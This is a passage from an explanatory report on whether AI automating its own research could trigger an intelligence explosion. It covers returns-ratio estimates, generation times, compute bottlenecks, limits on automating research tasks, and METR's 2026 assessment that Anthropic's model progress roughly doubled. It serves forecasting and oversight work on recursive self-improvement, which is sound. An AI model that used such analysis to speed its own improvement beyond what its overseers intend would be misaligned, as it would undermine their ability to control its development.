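| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a way of allocating resources | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Better scaffolds and post-training multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. Abilities that older systems lacked might double it again. These two adjustments give a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power every year and researchers in a software-only explosion would not. (Whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute is itself much disputed.) The threshold is in the middle of the final range, which depends at least as much on the adjustments, which are educated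 guesses, as on the data.

More recent estimates are also close to the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three ranges extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues list reasons the true ratio could be higher or lower. The estimates of software progress may include gains that came from growing compute, which would make them too high. Most of them leave out post-training, which would make them too low. They also measure how much compute developers need to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute is needed to run it.

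Another problem is that Jones's equation treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone can't sustain an acceleration, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. Improving capability alone can't either, because it spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding labour. Each has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must be above 1 for research to keep accelerating.

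For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth in what AI does with a given amount of compute (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth in staff at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold). On a logarithmic scale, this is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. For capability, measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, his ratio is 3.45. Both ratios are uncertain, and both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the spread of the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

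All these calculations concern research that AI does entirely or increasingly by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate unaided while people still do much of the work. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its data, a model gains about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. If efficiency and research effort grow at the same rate, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5) for progress to accelerate unaided.

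Anthropic's leading model gained 16 points after February 2025, and the company's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the true gain was probably smaller because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate. This was too little for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

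### Moore's law and the case against sustained growth

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. According to Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that maintaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that the productivity of semiconductor research falls by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity across a wide range of industries, products and firms.

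Even so, chips would easily pass the test. The 18-fold increase in the workforce is a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled some 20 times in about 40 years. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. Davidson's estimates of the returns ratio are about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though Eth and Davidson think these may be somewhat too high. Chip progress did not explode, because denser chips did not add researchers to the workforce, which grew only as fast as companies could hire people. If the chips had supplied their own researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the same diminishing returns, at least until factories became the limit.

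The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical for a different reason. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that leading defenders of the idea that self-improving AI will quickly far surpass people haven't adequately supported the growth they assume. One of these defenders is Bostrom, who calls the difficulty of making a system more intelligent "recalcitrance". According to *Summary*, an outline of the article on an online forum, Bostrom suggested that intelligence might keep doubling every 18 months, with recalcitrance falling as the system became more powerful. Thorstad replies that 50 years of enormous hardware gains have brought much smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising.

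He is surely right that a chip with twice the calculating power doesn't make a system twice as clever. This weakens any version of the model in which better software produces cleverer researchers instead of more of them. Such a version assumes that effective labour rises in proportion to capability, which Chan and colleagues concede is questionable. The objection has less force against L = CA when A means efficiency, since software that needs half the compute lets the same hardware run twice as many copies. The objection also shows only that rapid growth lacks support, not that it won't happen.

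Those who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion also argue that the number of AI researchers can grow far faster than the number of human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours, so the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models.

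Such a jump happens only once, and the returns ratio still determines whether growth accelerates afterwards. But a large enough jump could postpone the slowdown for a long time. In the fading case with λ = 0.75 and β = 1, a workforce 1,000 times as large speeds up progress about 180-fold. Growth then slows as efficiency rises, but so gradually that it would return to its original rate only after efficiency had risen a billionfold. If the workforce stayed at 1,000 times its old size instead of growing with efficiency, growth would return to that rate after efficiency had risen only about 180-fold.

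These numbers apply the equation far outside the range where economists have tested it. Chan and colleagues point out that the evidence for such models comes from growth of a few percent a year. If a thousandfold larger workforce can't find enough separate work to do, λ would fall sharply and most of the speed-up would disappear.

### Why the length of each round matters

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery helped the researchers immediately. But someone has to test an improvement and build it into the next system, which may also need months of training. Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, is the most important factor in whether a singularity is possible.

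He illustrates the point with a model that Ray Solomonoff, the inventor of Solomonoff induction, published in 1985. Suppose it takes two years to double the speed of computers, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. The faster computers let them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

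Infinitely many doublings fit into four years only because the rounds get shorter without limit. If no round could take less than a week, the researchers would reach that minimum after about seven doublings. Speed would then double every week, multiplying by more than a million billion (2⁵²) each year, but it would never become infinite.

Larger improvements don't get around this. If a new generation appeared every three months and squared the level of the last, a system starting at 10 would reach 100, then 10,000, and 10¹⁶ by the end of the year. But by any given date it would have gone through only a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain. Ord proves that a singularity requires rounds that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and gains that add up without limit. Even a constant gain per round meets the second condition.

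Each round of improvement is shortest when developers change only the scaffold, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model improves too. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print the finest chips could take decades. Developers could shorten training by giving up some of the gain from it. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer finishes in a third of the time while still putting ten times as much effective compute into the model. They think the need to train new models would probably delay an explosion, not prevent one. They may be right about very fast growth, but Ord seems right that training time would not fall below some minimum well above zero.

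He therefore considers growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches infinity to be the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. If each round improves the system by a fixed percentage, an explosion might go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and the technology improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
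3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster.
4. The system approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by modeling improvements like infections. His model has a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is above 1, the improvement's effect grows with each development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can double at most once every six months, however many researchers take part.

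In Burtsev's model, companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published work and shared tools. The combined number is 1.1.

It would be hard to tell from early data which kind of growth was under way. Suppose a system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the system would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its capability would remain finite at every date. People who saw only the first three months might wrongly conclude that it was heading for a singularity. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that progress could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape, since a steady tenfold speed-up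 would deliver a decade of progress every year.

### Where growth would level off

Even a strong feedback loop has to weaken eventually, because β rises as the remaining improvements become scarce. The simplest equation for this is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. At half the ceiling, growth in percentage terms is half what it was at the start, and at the ceiling it is zero.

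Ord describes several ceilings that might stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network could be far worse than some undiscovered kind of program. The best silicon chip could perform far below what physics allows. The available data might contain too little about certain subjects, especially things people know but never write down. Or the first system might have flaws that keep it from improving very far.

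Some limits on improvement are easy to calculate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, a perfect version could only double the speed. They also expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than others. Progress could then come in spurts that end when the parts AI can't improve take up most of the resources, as in Amdahl's law.

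Eth and Davidson see no reason for the overall ceiling to be just above human level. They expect that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while a person grows up, so there should be plenty of room to make learning more efficient. This is a good reason to expect some further progress, but it doesn't show how much.

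When growth accelerates, the height of the ceiling affects how far the process goes much more than how long it takes to get there. With r = 1.25 and the starting values in the table, A reaches 100 after 2.7 years and 10,000 after 3.6. If growth followed this path until it hit the ceiling, a ceiling of 10,000 would take less than a year longer to reach than a ceiling of 100.

### What is growing?

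Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each year. As Ord points out, this progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. Thorstad's claim that hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence has the same problem, since nobody agrees on a scale for intelligence.

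Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Measures with a maximum are the exception. Suppose a system's reliability improves from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and it becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

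Ord sees a similar weakness in a popular measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with an infinite time horizon could do every task of the type tested, however long, but might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

The equations in this section mostly measure efficiency, so Ord calls what they describe a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the gains might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the abilities that improve algorithms can accelerate without the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy doing so.

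## Would a shortage of computing power hold it back?

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, because nobody can reliably tell from theory alone which changes to a model will work. The equations for self-improvement mostly cover only the chips that run the researchers. If an owner runs a thousand times as many AI researchers without adding chips, most of the researchers may spend their time waiting for experimental results.

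### Three uses for the same chips

AI companies use their research compute to run experiments, train the models they release, and run AI systems that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of released models. Running AI assistants probably took up little of this compute until coding agents improved. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

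Suppose the example researcher's owner has 100,000 chips, enough to run a million copies in the earlier example. A staff of 1,000 people would have 100 chips each for their experiments. If the owner instead ran 500,000 copies on half the chips, the other half would give each copy a tenth of a chip for experiments, a thousandth of what each person had. The copies could choose their experiments more carefully and might have better ideas. The speedup would depend on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

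### How far can thought replace experiments?

Economists often use this formula for a process that combines two inputs:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and Y is the research they produce together. The number a sets the weight of compute relative to labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If K and L both start at 1, so does Y.

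Suppose that a is 0.5 and K stays at 1 while the owner adds labour. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L).

As L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero, so Y can never exceed 2. Unlimited researchers would only double the speed of research. With ρ = −0.25, the maximum is 16 (0.5⁻⁴). If ρ is zero or positive, there is no maximum. At exactly zero, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.25 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 |
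|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 120 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 71,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

The results differ by a factor of about two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 35,000 with a million times the labour. We can therefore learn little about what a million AI researchers would achieve from ordinary companies, where the mix of labour and equipment changes slowly.

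Even with a maximum speedup of 16 times, a year's progress would at first take about three weeks. But ideas get harder to find, and once extra labour stopped helping, nothing would make up for the growing difficulty.

### What four AI companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well compute and researchers can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher if compute is a good replacement for researchers, but the ratio should hardly have changed if each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

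Whitfill and Wu express the result as σ (sigma), the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is related to ρ by

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ),

so a σ above 1 means that ρ is positive and there is no ceiling. Their estimate was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6.

They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models near the size of its largest ones. If a company has ten times the compute but its largest models also take ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and σ came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run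 more experiments.

The disagreement is over whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Even if a test at a thousandth of full size predicts what will happen at full size, that test will need ten times as much computing power when the largest model does. To avoid this growth, researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller fractions of full size. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in increasingly large ones.

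In Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, a fixed stock of compute rules out an intelligence explosion in some of these cases. If ρ is positive, an explosion still requires a returns ratio above 1. If ρ is zero and a is 0.5, the ratio must be above 2, because labour has only half the weight. If ρ is negative, growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

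The data are too weak to settle which case is right. There are only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes in effect that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training in 2024, though that estimate defines the two categories differently.

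The more optimistic estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, although using AI labour would cost less than using people. A company could also ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

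### Davidson's case against a strict limit

Before this study, the main evidence came from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited labour could make AI research only about six times as fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, but gave several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research.

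Studies of factories measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. A washing machine factory may gain little from cleverer workers, but research depends heavily on ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median guess was six times.

Companies also get better at using a new mix of inputs once they have time to reorganise, so long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments early, get more out of small ones, or work on scaffolds and training data. A shortage of compute would block progress only if it blocked all of these routes.

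Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms have kept improving.

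This is good evidence against the extreme case where σ is zero, because progress should have slowed in that case. It is weaker evidence against a milder limit, because the companies were also hiring many more researchers, who may have partly made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With a thousand times the labour, research would go about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it would go about 20 or 316 times as fast. Scarce compute would therefore matter much more late in an explosion than at the beginning. Davidson bases his estimate of ρ partly on a judgement, formed in conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up of less than ten times is implausible, but nobody has measured the maximum.

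### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Progress might slow for another reason if compute stopped growing. Some innovations help large models much more than small ones, so part of what looks like progress in software may have come from larger training runs.

Epoch AI illustrates this with experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when both were trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and from the Chinchilla team's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In Tadepalli's account of the same research, changes that help equally at every size improved efficiency only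 about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The exact figures are uncertain because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the trend was extrapolated to 100,000 times as many. But if the pattern holds, past estimates of the returns ratio are too high, because the gains attributed to researchers came partly from applying a few old ideas to ever larger models. A million copies of the example researcher with a fixed training budget would have to replace those gains with new discoveries.

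Such innovations can also be hard to find without large experiments. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but this training became very valuable with larger models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many other ideas look good in small models but disappoint in large ones.

Better training data may help get around a shortage of computing power. AI researchers could write better practice environments without a larger training run, and Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved a good deal while training compute had grown little. It also thinks that software has been improving about tenfold a year, well above the threefold rate used in some estimates of the returns ratio. The higher rate would raise those estimates. On balance, though, Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, came to think an explosion less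 likely than before.

He gives about a 15% chance that software could advance 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a similar advance without more hardware. They emphasise opposite considerations, but their estimates overlap.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even with plenty of compute, research could stall on the tasks that still need a person. Tadepalli's model, which separates efficiency from capability, is about this limit. It divides research into many tasks and combines them with the same kind of formula that economists use for compute and labour. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people do the rest. If AI labour were unlimited, research could be at most

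(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do without AI. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an existing economic model, but considers values from 0 to 0.83.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

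When σ is zero, no task can make up for another, and the maximum speedup is the one given by Amdahl's law. Moderate substitution between tasks raises that maximum enormously. There is little reason to trust the larger numbers, since nobody has tested the formula anywhere near them, but they show that a few unautomated tasks don't necessarily keep progress slow.

Learning to do more kinds of task wouldn't overcome a shortage of computing power either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for its AI to do the work of 1,000 more. However many tasks the AI learns, the company can't get more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work until the software becomes more efficient or it gets more chips. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was a tighter limit than capability.

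Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in its tests to estimate how fast the human share of research shrinks. Each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If AI could do half of all research today, three doublings would raise that share to about 97%. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to software. If compute stopped growing, a doubling would take about 285 days.

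This calculation assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. Choosing a promising research direction might take an expert only an hour, yet still be too hard for a model that can complete month-long software projects. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

The example researcher is competent at every kind of thinking work, so this limit would mostly affect the less complete systems that come before it. A shortage of experiments would still affect the researcher. Tadepalli's model leaves out that shortage, so its result that 49% of simulations produced an explosion doesn't reflect one of the strongest reasons to doubt that one would happen.

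### How fast is the supply growing?

The arguments so far hold compute fixed, which is reasonable for an explosion that lasts a few months. Over several years, the supply of compute would grow a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much calculation, spending on hardware rises 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by

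1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. At that rate it would grow 1,000-fold in three years and 10-billion-fold in ten. They warn that all three factors are uncertain and that the errors multiply too.

Growth in spending is the factor most likely to hit a limit. Without it, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and after five years it would be about a hundredth of what the full trend predicts. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State. The same source projected in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies could still borrow, but lenders would have to expect the investment to earn a return.

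Larger projects also take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay between planning an expansion and using it:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
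| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors also tend to expand in steps, and they have to wait longer to see whether each one has paid off. On the trend at the time, an AI company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer delays to push this back to around 2035. Some companies move much faster than the estimates. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. AI might also eventually speed up design and construction elsewhere.

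The predicted slowdown is not yet clearly visible. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

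The compute used to train leading models can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the total supply of compute has been growing recently. Developers can keep this up for a while by using a larger share of their chips for training, but that leaves fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

More chips would raise the maximum speed of research even if labour were a poor replacement for compute. In the formula with ρ = −1, unlimited labour can at most double output with the original chips. With ten times as many chips, the maximum rises from 2 to 20 times the original output. The gain would be smaller, or absent, if the owner also trained larger models and every useful experiment had to grow with them.

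Better AI could help pay for those chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models earn more money, which buys more compute for the next generation. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. Money from a new model can buy existing chips within months, but if the money has to fund a new factory, the chips will arrive years later.

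## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026, AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research, so if better models speed up research, the effect should have begun to show. How strong the effect looks depends on whether a company reports how much of its code AI writes, how much more its staff get done, or how fast its models improve. Only the speed of model improvement corresponds to the growth rate in the equations for self-improvement, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

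### Code, productivity and progress

Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code and makes coding five times as fast. Coding used to take 40% of the researchers' time, and the rest of their work hasn't changed. By Amdahl's law, they now work

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) ≈ 1.47 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally (ρ = 0 and a = 0.5), they make discoveries √1.47 ≈ 1.21 times as fast. And if half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, which faster coding doesn't affect, then an AI that writes 90% of the code makes models improve only (1 + 1.21) / 2 ≈ 1.11 times as fast.

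These numbers are invented, but some of the gain will usually disappear at each step. The share of code written by AI is the least informative measure, since it would rise even if most of that code was unnecessary.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what this implies about researchers' productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on his analysis pointed out that if engineers used to spend half their time on code, and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double their output. By the same reasoning, an eightfold increase would mean coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time. It seems more likely that AI has sped up their other work too, or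 that they now write code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. Another commenter described the second possibility, in which people test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. Redwood calls this "4x serial labor acceleration" and thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing it. It includes meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding, so an engineer who codes four times as fast could fall well short of it.

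Surveys can also err in the other direction. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

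### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free tokens for the work. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

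METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team shared this judgement (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. In one analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Other analyses give different answers.

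| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range allowing for uncertainty in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

As the third row illustrates, the size of an acceleration depends on the scale used to measure it. The index depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and a different assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data alone which is right. If the true figure were 1.1, the bottom of the range, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

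If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration. However, newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

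An earlier analysis of that step, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, offered two reasons for doubt. The first is that Mythos Preview may have used more training compute than the trend predicts, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. METR, which had data that outsiders lacked, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The second is that Anthropic may work harder on the benchmarks in its own index than on those that Epoch AI uses. Ramez Naam tried to correct for this difference by converting Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. When METR includes models from all developers in its calculation, the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times, which suggests that Anthropic's own scores may overstate it. METR also considers the opposite explanation, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

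### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without AI. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 / 1.2). METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

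Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In the interviews Brinsa quotes, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

People were still mostly directing the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". AI assistance of this kind is a weaker form of feedback than an agent rewriting its own scaffold, as in some experiments, but it acts on the leading models themselves. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

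Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a reader would need to judge the 80% figure or the claim about bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

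Anthropic says it redacted the details because they are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR, the only other organisation to have seen the evidence. She declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

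### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubled progress implies a much larger gain in research labour, reversing the steps of the 90% example. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose software used to supply a share s of it, and compute keeps growing at the old rate. To double overall progress, software has to improve

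1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because METR's estimate may be too high. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of this number, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required gain is larger still. Her rough figure is 10 times. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

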